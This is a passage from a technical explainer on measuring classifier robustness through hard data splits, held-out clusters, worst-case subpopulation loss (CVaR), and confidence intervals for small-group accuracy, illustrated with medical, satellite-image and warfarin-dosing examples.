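Different methods may have different hardest splits. Recaido and Kovalerchuk tested all eight methods on the same 68 tumours, so their results show how the methods compare on one hard split but not how each performs on its own hardest split. Huber and colleagues chose test sets that surround the mistakes of a linear classifier, so these sets may be especially hard for linear classifiers. To apply the criterion fairly, an evaluator would have to search for a hard split separately for each method, with equal effort.

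A useless classifier can even score best on a very hard split. One that always answers "benign" would score 65% on any test set with the same mix of classes as the breast cancer data. On the 50 tumours that Huber and colleagues chose with the improved chart, the best of the eight methods scored 60%. The evaluator should therefore also require a minimum average accuracy, and compare every score on a hard split with that of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

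### Learning to Split

Charts and linear scores are of little use for photographs or long texts. Bao and Barzilay (2022), in *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection*, train a neural network to find hard splits in such data. Their method uses two programs. The Splitter decides which cases go into the training part, and the Predictor is the classifier that learns from them. They work as follows:

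1. The Splitter divides the data at random.
2. A new Predictor learns from the training part and classifies the cases in the test part.
3. The Splitter learns to move cases that the Predictor got right into the training part, and to leave the ones it got wrong in the test part.
4. The Splitter divides the whole dataset again, and the process repeats from step 2 until the gap in accuracy between the two parts stops growing. This usually takes fewer than 50 rounds.

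Two penalties prevent trivial splits. One keeps about three quarters of the data in the training part, so the Predictor has enough examples. The other keeps the mix of classes similar in both parts, which rules out training on one class and testing on another.

The Splitter assigns each case to a part based on the case's content and label, so similar cases tend to end up together. This makes the cases in the test part more likely to have something in common. A simpler approach would be to train one classifier and put all its mistakes in the test part. Bao and Barzilay reject this because the result might break both limits and would miss rare cases that happened to be in the original training part.

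In one experiment, the Predictor had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. It scored 79.4% with a random split but only 27.8% with the split the program found, below the 33% expected from guessing among three equally common answers. On the training part of that split, it scored 93.6%.

The split used the misleading cue described earlier, that words such as "never" often appear in contradictions. Most examples with such words were contradictions in the training part, but most were not in the test part, so a model that relied on the cue would often be wrong. A result below guessing is therefore plausible, but the model learned from data in which the cue was even stronger than usual.

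Bao and Barzilay also checked whether the splits matched known properties of the data. In a set of chemical compounds, the program put 42% of those that activate a certain hormone receptor in the test part. Among those that were also active in another laboratory test, it put 83% there. The program found this chemically meaningful group without any information about the other test.

Better evidence comes from using the splits to improve training. Bao and Barzilay used the split to divide each class into two groups, then trained a model to do well on the worst group. On the Waterbirds photographs, this raised accuracy on the worst known group from 64.8% to 86.1%. On the CelebA faces, it rose from 41.1% to 83.3%, although average accuracy fell from 95.8% to 87.2%. The program did not use the labels for the known groups, so the splits must have captured much of the weakness that those labels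 describe.

The program cannot find a weakness if the dataset has no examples that expose it. Bao and Barzilay imagine a classifier that must tell white dogs from polar bears. If every dog is on grass and every bear is in snow, no split can reveal that the classifier relies on the background. The data would need to include at least a few bears on grass.

If some labels are wrong, a program that looks for a hard split can put all the correctly labelled cases in the training part and the mislabelled ones in the test part. The model then scores low because the test labels are wrong. Bao and Barzilay warn that a developer who tries to raise such a score will only teach the model to memorise errors. Someone should therefore check at least a sample of the test labels before anyone acts on the result.

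### Holding out whole clusters

An evaluator can also create hard splits without looking at any classifier's mistakes. In *Clustering-based Source-aware Assessment of True Robustness for Learning Models*, Kilinc and Uysal (2017) divided 70,000 images of handwritten digits into five clusters per digit, grouping similar shapes such as upright or slanted ones. For each hard split, they held out one whole cluster of each digit, chosen at random, for testing. For comparison, they made ordinary splits that held out a fifth of every cluster. They repeated each experiment 100 times.

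| Learning method | Test set shares clusters with the training data | Test set has only new clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 97.50% | 80.28% |
| Simple neural network | 98.64% | 87.92% |
| Smallest image network | 99.29% | 94.09% |
| Largest image network | 99.55% | 98.01% |

The first and last methods differ by about two points on ordinary splits, but by almost 18 on shapes missing from the training data. Adding training images also helped mainly on the new clusters. In a version of the experiment that used a different clustering method, increasing the training set from 10,000 to 56,000 images raised the largest network's accuracy by only half a point on ordinary splits, but by more than two points on new clusters. None of the added images came from the clusters in the test set.

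These figures are averages over random choices of clusters, so they do not describe the hardest split. Five clusters for each of ten digits give nearly ten million combinations, and some that Kilinc and Uysal did not try may be much harder. They also recorded each network's highest test accuracy at any point during training, which makes all the networks look slightly better than they would be in practice.

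Because the clusters do not depend on a classifier's mistakes, a low score is not built into the method as it is with the overlap interval. The same test set is also equally fair to every method. But the clusters may not match any difference that matters in use. When Kilinc and Uysal used the other clustering method, the support vector machine scored 84.44% on the new clusters, about four points higher than before.

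### When a hard split resembles real use

A hard split resembles real use if future cases could differ from the training data in the same way the test cases do. For example, a hospital that buys a classifier developed elsewhere will use it on patients and scanners that the developer never saw. The developer can imitate this by training on data from all but one hospital, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each hospital. The lowest score is a reasonable warning of how poorly the classifier might do at a new hospital, although it could be more unusual than any hospital in the data.

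The same applies to people. Kilinc and Uysal describe an earlier study of a program that recognised physical activities. Its error rate was much higher when it was tested on volunteers who were not in the training data than when every volunteer was in both the training and test data. A company that sells the program to new customers needs the first error rate, but if each customer has to record some examples before using it, the second is closer to what they will experience. Bao and Barzilay mention similar practices in chemistry and biology, where researchers hold out whole families of molecules or whole batches of cells.

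A split found by searching for mistakes is often only a stress test. In the breast cancer example, the model that scored 76.47% was trained without the 16 unusual benign tumours. The developer would normally train the final model on all 683 tumours, including those 16, so no doctor would use the model that scored 76.47%. The figure is relevant only if new patients will have other kinds of tumour missing from the dataset.

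A hard test set also has a different mix of cases from normal use. On the breast cancer data, the classifier that Huber and colleagues retrained had an accuracy of 79.74% on the hard test set, where it made 31 mistakes, but it made none on the cases it had learned from. A clinic whose patients had the same mix as the full dataset might therefore expect an accuracy of about 95.5%.

An evaluator can decide which kind of test a split provides by looking for what the held-out cases have in common. If most come from one scanner or show one type of tumour, a similar batch could arrive in practice, so the evaluator can treat them as a suspected weak group and test the method on new cases of the same kind. If all they share is being near the boundary between two classes, a clinic is unlikely to receive a long run of them, and the score is more a measure of how much the method depends on having a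 few borderline examples to learn from.

Some datasets are too small for any realistic split. *Data-efficient crack quantification in lithium-ion cathodes using foundation model transfer* (2026) studied a model that finds cracks in battery materials. The researchers had only three microscope images, each showing a different stage of ageing, and cut them into overlapping tiles. With a random split, a typical test tile shared about half its area with a training tile, so the test could not show how well the model would do on a new image. But holding out a whole image would have removed one stage of ageing from the training data. A low score could then have meant that the model does poorly on new images, or only that it had never seen that stage. The researchers would need several images of each stage to distinguish the two.

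## Measuring the worst accuracy over every subpopulation of a minimum size

In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li and colleagues estimate a model's lowest accuracy over all subpopulations that make up at least a minimum share of the data. The evaluator only has to choose that share, such as 10%, and the attributes that define subpopulations, such as age and type of scanner. The method doesn't require a list of groups, as worst-group accuracy does, or training new models, as a search for the hardest split does.

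### Subpopulations and conditional risk

Li and colleagues call the attributes Z and the minimum share α. They measure performance with a loss, a number that is higher for worse predictions. The simplest loss for a classifier is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The average loss is then the error rate, and the worst accuracy at a minimum share is one minus the worst average loss.

The conditional risk, μ(Z), is the expected loss among all cases with the same values of Z. If Z consists of age and scanner type, the conditional risk for 70-year-olds imaged with the old scanner is the classifier's error rate on all such patients, including those outside the test set.

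A subpopulation can be any selection of cases that depends only on Z, as long as it contains at least a share α of the data. It does not need a name or a simple description. It might combine the youngest and the oldest patients, or include a random half of the 70-year-olds. The measure is

W_α = the highest average of μ(Z) over all subpopulations with a share of at least α

If Z contains age, sex and scanner type, the measure covers every combination of the three that is large enough. The evaluator does not have to divide age into bands or decide which attributes to combine.

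### Why the worst case is a tail average

Although there may be infinitely many such subpopulations, the worst one consists of the cases with the highest conditional risk, taken in descending order until they make up a share α of the data. Swapping any of these cases for others, or adding more, cannot raise the average. W_α is therefore the average conditional risk over the worst α of the data.

Suppose a classifier has these error rates in five age bands:

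| Age | Share of patients | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 10% | 10% |
| 20–39 | 30% | 2% |
| 40–59 | 30% | 4% |
| 60–79 | 20% | 6% |
| 80 and over | 10% | 20% |

Its overall error rate is 6%. With a minimum share of 20%, the worst subpopulation consists of the oldest and youngest bands, and its error rate is (0.1 × 20 + 0.1 × 10) / 0.2 = 15%. With a minimum share of 25%, it also needs a quarter of the patients aged 60 to 79, and the error rate falls to 13.2%. Other minimum shares give these results:

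| Minimum share | 10% | 20% | 25% | 40% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst accuracy | 80% | 85% | 86.8% | 89.5% | 90.8% | 94% |

Investors use the same kind of average, under the name conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), to describe how much a portfolio loses in its worst outcomes. Li and colleagues calculate it with a standard formula from that field:

W_α = min over η of [η + (1/α) × average of max(μ(Z) − η, 0)]

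The best value of η is the cutoff between the worst fraction α of the data and the rest. For a minimum share of 25%, the cutoff is 6%, the error rate of the band that only partly belongs to the worst subpopulation. The oldest band's error rate exceeds the cutoff by 14 points and the youngest band's by 4, so the average excess over all patients is 0.1 × 14 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.8 points. Dividing by 0.25 gives 7.2 points, and adding the cutoff gives 13.2%, as before.

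### From a group table to the subset bound

Adding an attribute to Z never lowers the worst-case loss, because every subpopulation that the old attributes could define is still available. The choice of Z therefore places the measure between two extremes.

If Z is one coarse attribute, the result is close to what a table of accuracy by group would show. In the age example, a minimum share of 10% gives exactly the accuracy of the worst band. A larger minimum share mixes that band with easier ones.

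If Z includes both the input and the true label, it determines whether a fixed classifier is right about each case. The conditional risk is then always 0 or 1, and the measure reduces to the subset bound from earlier, which cannot reverse a ranking by overall accuracy. For the classifier in the example, the worst-case accuracy at a minimum share of 20% would be 70%, compared with 85% when Z is age alone.

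The measure is most useful between these extremes, because it averages the losses of similar cases before selecting the worst averages. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) compares this with taking the tail of the individual losses, which gives the same result whether the high losses are scattered across many kinds of case or concentrated in one. Averaging first distinguishes the two situations, because scattered mistakes leave every conditional risk (the average loss among similar cases) close to the overall error rate.

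### Estimating the worst-case loss

An evaluator can see whether a classifier was wrong about one 73-year-old, but not its error rate on all patients like that one. With five age bands, counting the mistakes in each is enough. With many attributes, few test cases share the same values, so Li and colleagues train a second model, here called the risk model, to estimate the conditional risk. The procedure needs labelled cases that played no part in training the classifier:

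1. Divide the cases into two or more parts, and set one part aside.
2. On the remaining cases, train the risk model to predict the classifier's loss from Z.
3. Apply the risk model to the part set aside, and average the highest α of its predictions.
4. Compare the predicted and actual losses of the cases in that tail, and add the average difference to the result.
5. Repeat with each of the other parts set aside in turn, and average the estimates.

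The separation matters because a flexible risk model can memorise individual mistakes. If the evaluator took the tail average on the cases used to fit that model, the result could move towards the subset bound.

The original method stopped at the tail average, and Li and colleagues later added the correction in step 4. Suppose the risk model predicts an error rate of 15% for the worst fifth of the cases set aside, but the classifier is actually wrong about 18% of them. The correction adds three points, raising the estimate to 18%. In effect, the corrected figure is the actual error rate on the cases the risk model ranked as worst. These cases form one subpopulation of the required size, and the true worst one must be at least as bad. Chance aside, a poor risk model will therefore make the classifier look safer than it is.

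Li and colleagues prove that the corrected estimate converges at the usual rate, so four times as much data halves the margin of error, even if the risk model converges more slowly. The proof assumes that the conditional risk varies smoothly around the cutoff, which fails when every attribute is categorical and many cases have the same risk. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) develops a similar estimator and handles ties by adding a little random noise to the predicted risks. Li and colleagues argue that this estimator does not properly correct the bias, because it treats the cutoff as a separate quantity to estimate. The difference may be small in practice, because the value of the CVaR formula changes little near the best cutoff.

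A small minimum share also requires much more data. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, estimating a tail average takes about 1/α times as many cases as estimating an ordinary average to the same precision, where α is the minimum share. If α is 5%, that is twenty times as many.

### The robustness certificate

An evaluator who cannot choose a minimum share can instead set the highest acceptable loss. Li and colleagues define α* as the smallest share at which the worst-case loss stays within that limit, and call it a certificate of robustness. A smaller α* is better because the limit then holds for smaller subpopulations too.

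In the age example, α* is 20% if the highest acceptable error rate is 15%, and about 43% if it is 10%. The second figure is much larger than the tenth of patients who belong to a band with an error rate above 10%, because a subpopulation can combine these patients with many easier ones and still average more than 10%. An α* of 43% therefore does not mean that the classifier fails 43% of patients, or that it does badly on every smaller group. For example, patients aged 60 to 79 make up only 20% of the data, and their error rate is 6%.

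*A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* applies a closely related measure to a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. The researchers used records of 60,998 hospital stays and chose 91 attributes, including more than 80 medical conditions. The model's AUC was 0.986 on all patients and 0.919 on the worst 5%. As a minimum they chose 0.944, the AUC of a simpler baseline model on the full dataset. The model fell below this level on worst-case subsets of about 10% or less, so α* was roughly 10%. (The researchers chose each subset by its expected loss and then calculated its AUC, so another subset of the same size might have a lower AUC.)

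They then used a form of slice discovery to describe the patients in the worst tenth. This revealed the weak subgroup mentioned earlier, patients with both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease, for whom the AUC was 0.81. These 562 patients made up less than 1% of the data, too few for a 10% certificate to cover.

### Predicting warfarin doses

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but the right dose can differ tenfold between patients, and a wrong one can cause serious harm. An earlier study found that a simple linear model predicted the dose better on average than several more complicated models. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether the linear model also performed well on the worst subpopulations.

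Li and colleagues used data on 4,788 patients whose doctors had found the right dose by trial and error. The measure works for numerical predictions as well as for classes, so the models could predict the square root of the dose, with squared error as the loss. Z contained all the models' inputs about a patient, including age, race, genetic markers and other medicines. To suggest a minimum share, they used that of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 and over, which was 5% of the dataset.

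The linear model did about as well as the three alternatives (ridge regression, random forests and boosted trees) at every minimum share down to 5%. This supports using the simplest model, but it does not show that any of the four models is safe. On the worst 5% of patients, the loss was up to six times the average, so those patients accounted for up to 30% of the total loss.

The recorded attributes may not be enough to predict some of these patients' doses well. All four models had similar results, which is consistent with that explanation. If it is right, switching between these models would not help, and a hospital would need new information about these patients or closer monitoring of their doses.

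### Choosing a model for satellite images

In the second experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether the measure could identify, from old data alone, which model would do best on future data. The models sorted satellite images into 62 types of building or land use. They trained on 76,863 images from 2002 to 2013. Li and colleagues calculated the worst-case loss on 11,483 other images from the same period, then checked the models on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018.

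Three of the models first learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The fourth was based on CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images. Without further training, CLIP classified only 19.3% of the satellite images correctly. After training on satellite images, it reached 70.2% but lost much of its robustness to new conditions. Li and colleagues therefore averaged the parameters of the two versions, giving the further-trained version a weight of 40%, which brought accuracy close to that of the other models.

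They measured cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct class. A confident mistake therefore costs more than a hesitant one. The combined CLIP model had an average loss of only 1.6, so they adjusted its confidence until its loss matched the highest average among the other three. An evaluator looking only at averages would then have had no reason to prefer it:

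| Model | Accuracy, 2002–2013 | Average loss, 2002–2013 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Accuracy in Africa, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, combined | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 33% |
| DenseNet, trained for robustness | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 31% |

The second DenseNet had the lowest average loss but also the lowest accuracy on the later images. CLIP had the lowest worst-case loss, and its advantage grew as the minimum share became smaller. Z consisted of longitude, latitude, region, year and cloud cover, and in some tests also the true class. Including the class made the results much worse for every model, because some types of land use were far harder to recognise than others.

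Li and colleagues also compared two weaker models with versions of CLIP adjusted to match them:

| Model | Accuracy, 2002–2013 | Average loss | Loss on the worst 10% | Accuracy, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, first version | 47% | 2.84 | 3.47 | 45% |
| ResNet-18 | 48% | 2.84 | 5.05 | 40% |
| CLIP, second version | 51% | 3.07 | 3.54 | 48% |
| VGG-11 | 51% | 3.06 | 6.07 | 45% |

In both pairs, the model with the lower worst-case loss was more accurate on later images. However, the differences in worst-case loss partly reflect the models' confidence. A useless model that gave all 62 classes the same probability would have a loss of 4.13 on every image, so its loss on the worst 10% would be lower than that of both ResNet-18 and VGG-11. Adjusting CLIP's confidence probably evened out its losses in a similar way. Accuracy on later images is better evidence that CLIP was more robust,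 because the adjustment does not change which class a model ranks first. CLIP's advantage in accuracy was three to five points overall and five to seven points in Africa.

The risk model also underestimated the most extreme losses. It did so more severely for the models trained on ImageNet, so this error probably did not create CLIP's advantage. Li and colleagues left a thorough study of the right-or-wrong loss to future work, so an evaluator who wants the worst accuracy rather than the worst cross-entropy cannot assume that the method would rank these models the same way.

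### Choosing the attributes and the minimum share

The measure cannot detect a weakness unrelated to the attributes in Z. If a classifier does badly on images from one scanner and Z contains only age and sex, the worst-case accuracy may still be high. But including every available attribute in Z makes the conditional risk harder to estimate, and may produce a worst-case subpopulation that no hospital would see.

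Subbaswamy and colleagues reduce this second problem by letting some attributes change while holding the distribution of others fixed. They studied a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and asked how well it would perform if doctors ordered laboratory tests differently for the same kinds of patients. The worst subpopulation therefore needed the same mix of demographics and disease as the full dataset.

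Doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients at the first hospital and 23% at a second hospital. In the first hospital's data, the worst subpopulation with an ordering rate of 23% made up 39% of the patients. The model's estimated accuracy on that subpopulation was close to its actual accuracy at the second hospital. This is encouraging, though the two hospitals belonged to the same network and had similar patients.

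Even with some attributes fixed, the worst case can be unrealistic. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives an example in which the worst 20% consists of healthy patients who all had a laboratory test and sick patients who did not. This subpopulation exists if at least a fifth of the healthy patients had the test and at least a fifth of the sick ones did not, but no hospital would test only its healthy patients. Thams and colleagues instead ask the evaluator to specify how far the testing rates could plausibly change. This requires more knowledge of the hospital but makes the worst case easier to interpret.

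The choice of α can also decide whether a classifier passes. In the age example, the classifier meets a requirement of 85% accuracy when the minimum share is 20% but not when it is 10%. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, recommends fixing the loss, the tail size and the acceptable risk before looking at the results, and reporting how many observations the tail contains. With 1,000 test cases and a minimum share of 5%, the worst-case figure depends mostly on 50 of them. Plotting the worst-case loss for a range of shares shows how much the conclusion depends on α. Li and colleagues also describe a weighted average over several shares.

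Some cases may have no recorded outcome. A hospital might know the true diagnosis only for patients whom a doctor sent for a biopsy, so the classifier's mistakes on everyone else go undetected. *Hidden Tails* (2026) deals with this by assuming a limit on how much the outcome probabilities can differ between recorded and unrecorded cases. The worst-case figure then depends on that limit as well as on Z and α.

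## Small samples and false alarms in worst-group figures

A worst-group figure is often based on very few cases. In a group of 50, each mistake lowers accuracy by two percentage points. Chance also distorts the lowest figure more than the others, because a group with an unlucky sample is more likely to come last.

### Why the lowest of many figures is too low

Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on each of 20 groups, and an evaluator tests it on 50 cases from each. Each group's measured accuracy varies between samples with a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points. The lowest of the 20 figures will average about 82%, and there is a 39% chance that at least one group scores 80% or less. An evaluator who looks only at the lowest figure may report that group as weak even though the classifier is equally accurate on all 20.

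If k groups all have the same true accuracy a, and each has n cases, then

expected lowest accuracy ≈ a − c × √(a(1 − a)/n)

Here c is how far the lowest of k random draws from a normal distribution falls below the mean on average, in standard deviations. It is 1.03 for four groups and 1.87 for twenty. With a true accuracy of 90% everywhere, the formula gives these results:

| Number of groups | Expected lowest, 50 cases each | Expected lowest, 200 cases each | Expected lowest, 500 cases each |
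|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 85.6% | 87.8% | 88.6% |
| 10 | 83.5% | 86.7% | 87.9% |
| 20 | 82.1% | 86.0% | 87.5% |
| 100 | 79.4% | 84.7% | 86.6% |

The bias is much smaller when one group really is far worse than the rest. That group then comes last in almost every sample, and its observed accuracy averages close to its true accuracy.

An evaluator can limit the problem by measuring the lowest-scoring group again on held-back cases, as with a discovered group. The original figure is too low on average, while the new one is an unbiased estimate of that group's accuracy. But a different group may be the true worst, so on average the new figure is at or above the true worst-group accuracy.

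### When the worst group keeps changing

In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) studied classifiers that return a set of possible labels instead of a single one. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the correct label, and the target was 90%. They measured coverage on the four groups of Waterbirds and the four groups of CelebA, using many random splits of the data.

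When all groups shared one score threshold for including labels in the prediction set, the same group had the lowest coverage in 85% to 100% of evaluations for ordinarily trained models. With one of these models, coverage was 89% over all Waterbirds images but only 51% for waterbirds on land. When each group had its own threshold, most of the gap disappeared, and no group came last in more than 41% of evaluations. Among four equal groups, each would come last 25% of the time by chance.

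Even then, the lowest group coverage averaged only 86.6% on Waterbirds and 88.0% on CelebA. Octadion and colleagues used the same group sizes to simulate a method with a true coverage of 90% in every group, and its lowest group coverage averaged 87.0% on Waterbirds and 88.5% on CelebA. Most of the remaining shortfall therefore came from reporting only the lowest group's figure.

The same simulation works for accuracy. The evaluator assumes every group has the overall accuracy, simulates random results for groups of the same sizes several thousand times, and counts how often the lowest group accuracy is as low as the real one. With 20 groups of 50 cases and an overall accuracy of 90%, a lowest accuracy of 80% or less could easily occur by chance. A lowest accuracy of 70% or less would occur by chance only about 0.15% of the time, so it would be strong evidence of a weak group.

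In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) tested how worst-group accuracy changes as the number of groups grows. They redrew photographs of subjects such as birds, aircraft and textures in styles such as Chinese art or autumn leaves, and treated each combination of subject and style as a group. In the training data, each subject appeared mostly in one style. They increased the number of subjects and styles from two of each to twelve of each, which raised the number of groups from 4 to 144. On the aircraft and texture datasets, worst-group accuracy fell to zero or nearly zero, although accuracy across all groups could remain fairly high.

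Mussard and colleagues attribute part of this to the statistics of the minimum. Their formula gives an expected drop of 2.45 standard deviations for 20 groups, but this is an upper limit, and the true value for normally distributed figures is 1.87. Chance cannot explain all of it, because adding subjects also makes the task harder by giving the classifier more classes to confuse.

A noisy minimum is also a poor basis for choosing a model's settings. Mussard and colleagues trained models with many different settings and chose among them on validation data, which they kept separate from the test data. They chose by overall accuracy, by worst-group accuracy, or by the average accuracy of the three worst groups. These are the worst-group accuracies of the chosen models on the test data, with 64 groups:

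| Dataset | Chosen by overall accuracy | Chosen by worst group | Chosen by three worst groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 19.8% | 21.5% | 22.7% |
| Birds | 85.3% | 84.2% | 94.2% |
| Dogs | 31.2% | 34.9% | 34.3% |
| Plants | 64.3% | 59.5% | 66.9% |
| Aerial photographs | 56.9% | 55.5% | 59.1% |
| Textures | 5.4% | 4.3% | 6.6% |

Choosing by average accuracy on the three worst groups did better than choosing by the single worst group on five of the six datasets, even though the final test was accuracy on the single worst group. Choosing by overall accuracy also did better than choosing by the worst group on four datasets. But only the differences for birds and plants are large compared with their margins of error, and with 16 groups, the three-group average did better on only three of the six datasets. Averaging several low groups therefore seems most useful when the data has dozens of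 groups.

### A perfect score on a small group

Small samples can also hide a weak group. A classifier with a true accuracy of 80% on some type of scan has an 11% chance of getting all ten right in a sample of ten.

When a classifier makes no mistakes on n cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. At that rate, it would get all n cases right about 5% of the time, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is close to 0.05. A perfect score on 30 scans is therefore compatible with an error rate as high as about 10%, and a perfect score on 300 with a rate as high as about 1%. If an evaluator tests 20 groups and wants 95% confidence that the upper limits for all of them hold at once, the limit for a group with no mistakes rises to about 6/n.

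### An interval for each group

Reporting an interval with each figure guards against both errors. The textbook 95% interval for an observed accuracy p is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), but it has zero width when the classifier makes no mistakes. The Wilson interval avoids this:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. If a classifier gets 45 of 50 scans right, the Wilson interval runs from 78.6% to 95.7%. If it gets all 50 right, the interval runs from 92.9% to 100%. An exact interval, calculated directly from the binomial distribution, is slightly wider for the 45 correct scans, at 78.2% to 96.7%. Exact intervals contain the true accuracy at least 95% of the time, whereas Wilson intervals can contain it slightly less often than that for some true accuracies.

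Another common method is the bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the test cases, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the accuracy on each. It works badly within very small groups. If a group of ten has no mistakes, every resample will have none, and the interval again has zero width. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, tested such intervals on hospital records of people with diabetes. When they bootstrapped each group separately, the intervals contained the true value less often than they should have. Intervals that used one estimate of the variation for all groups, adjusted for group size, contained it about as often as they should have.

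### Correcting for the number of groups

With 20 independent 95% confidence intervals, there is a 64% chance that at least one misses the true value. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% risk of a miss by the number of groups. With 20 groups, each interval needs 99.75% confidence, so z rises from 1.96 to 3.02. The correction also works when groups share members, but the intervals are then wider than necessary.

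In the face classification tests by Aslam and colleagues, the network scored 65.91% on its worst combination of attributes in UTKFace, compared with 92.34% overall. That group may have had only 44 images, in which case the ordinary Wilson interval is 51% to 78%. Correcting for 243 combinations raises the upper limit to about 86%, still well below the overall accuracy. The network almost certainly does worse on that group, but its true accuracy there could be far from 66%.

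Before collecting data, the evaluator can estimate how many cases each group needs. For an expected accuracy a and a margin of error d,

n = z² × a(1 − a)/d²

For a margin of five percentage points, this gives the following approximate sizes:

| Groups tested together | Cases per group at 90% accuracy | Total at 90% accuracy | Cases per group at 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 140 | 325 |
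| 4 | 225 | 900 | 525 |
| 20 | 330 | 6,600 | 770 |
| 100 | 440 | 44,000 | 1,020 |

Correcting for 20 groups instead of one multiplies the cases needed per group by only 2.4. Most of the increase in total cases comes from having 20 groups to fill. A group on which the classifier may do badly also needs more cases, because results vary more when accuracy is closer to 50%.

These formulas assume that the cases are independent. Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed a test of speech recognition systems that used 4,282 recordings of only 105 speakers. When they treated every recording as independent, they found evidence that some combinations of race and gender had an effect beyond the separate effects of each. When they first averaged each speaker's recordings, the intervals became much wider and that evidence disappeared. A hospital with several scans from each patient should likewise base its sample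 size on the number of patients.

### Borrowing strength from other groups

Often the extra cases do not exist. Herlihy and colleagues give the example of a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients, of whom 2,689 were women, 620 were women over 80, and only 6 were Hispanic women over 80. Dividing the patients by race, age and gender produced 32 groups, nearly half of which had fewer than 25 members.

One response is to combine each group's own result with information from the other groups. The simplest version, called shrinkage, moves each figure towards the overall average:

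estimate = overall + w × (observed − overall), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the groups' true accuracies, and σ²/n is the variance due to chance. The evaluator estimates both from the data. Suppose overall accuracy is 90%, τ is 4 points and σ is 30 points. A group with an observed accuracy of 80% would get an estimate of 88.5% if it had 10 cases, 85.3% if it had 50, and 81.0% if it had 500.

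This method assumes that the true accuracies roughly follow a bell curve around a common average, and that σ is the same in every group. The first assumption is risky in a search for the worst group. If the classifier is 50% accurate on one group and the evaluator has 10 cases from it, the estimate will average about 84%. Shrinkage reduces the typical error across groups, but it can make the one group where the classifier fails look almost normal.

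The method that Herlihy and colleagues propose uses more information. It predicts each group's accuracy by adding up a baseline, a contribution from each attribute (such as being over 80), and a contribution specific to that combination of attributes. It can also include other facts about the group, such as its average number of earlier hospital stays. The program chooses the contributions that minimise

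sum over groups of (n/σ²) × (predicted − observed)² + λ × sum of the absolute contributions

The first part keeps the predictions close to the observed figures, especially for large groups. The second part, known as a lasso penalty, pushes unnecessary contributions to zero. If λ is zero, each group keeps its own observed figure, and if λ is very large, every group gets the same average. Cross-validation chooses a value in between. The method works best when groups that share an attribute have similar accuracy, or when the other facts explain the differences.

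To test their method, Herlihy and colleagues treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population and repeatedly drew test sets of 5,000. Both their method and simple shrinkage were much more accurate than figures calculated separately for each group, particularly for groups of 25 or fewer. Their method tended to be the most accurate on those small groups. Its intervals contained the true value about as often as they should and were up to 20% narrower than ordinary ones. The researchers know of no standard way to calculate intervals for the simple shrinkage methods they tested.

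Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, pool information about the classifier's scores instead of its accuracy. Any score below the threshold for predicting disease leads to the same prediction, but a score far below it is stronger evidence than one just below it that the classifier would make the same prediction for similar patients. Miller and colleagues fit a second model that predicts the distribution of scores from patients' true class, group and other characteristics. They then simulate many scores for each group and use them to calculate measures such as the false positive rate.

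This requires a classifier that outputs scores and a second model that describes them well. In one test by Miller and colleagues, the scores depended on combinations of attributes, and a second model that ignored combinations gave worse estimates than the small groups' own data. They therefore recommend checking how well the second model predicts scores it has not seen. If it does worse than a smoothed histogram of the group's own scores, the evaluator should improve the model or return to the ordinary group figure. Their intervals were also slightly too narrow. Herlihy and colleagues compared the two methods on diabetes records and found that these intervals missed the true value much more often than they should.

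Hospitals that buy the same classifier could also share results to improve their estimates. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) describes a shrinkage method that can use results from other customers, who need to share only the average and number of cases for each group. It improved the estimates even with only one other customer. Like simple shrinkage, it assumes that the group figures are roughly normally distributed and that their variance differs only with group size.

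### Guarantees over many groups at once

*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) points out that Bayesian estimates, which combine the data with prior assumptions, may be more accurate than ordinary ones but do not support the same statistical analysis as a confidence interval. An evaluator who must vouch for every group needs confidence limits that hold for all groups at once. The Bonferroni correction provides such limits, but it ignores the fact that results for overlapping groups, such as "women", "women over 60" and "women over 60 who smoke", tend to rise and fall together.

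Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap to take account of this overlap. For accuracy, their method works roughly as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of the same size from the whole test set, with repeats allowed.
2. For every group, calculate how far the accuracy in this sample is above the accuracy in the original test set.
3. Scale these differences by group size, so that the smallest groups do not dominate, and record the largest.
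4. Repeat this many times, and find the value that the largest difference exceeds in only 5% of the samples.
5. Convert this value back to each group's scale and subtract it from the group's observed accuracy to get a lower limit.

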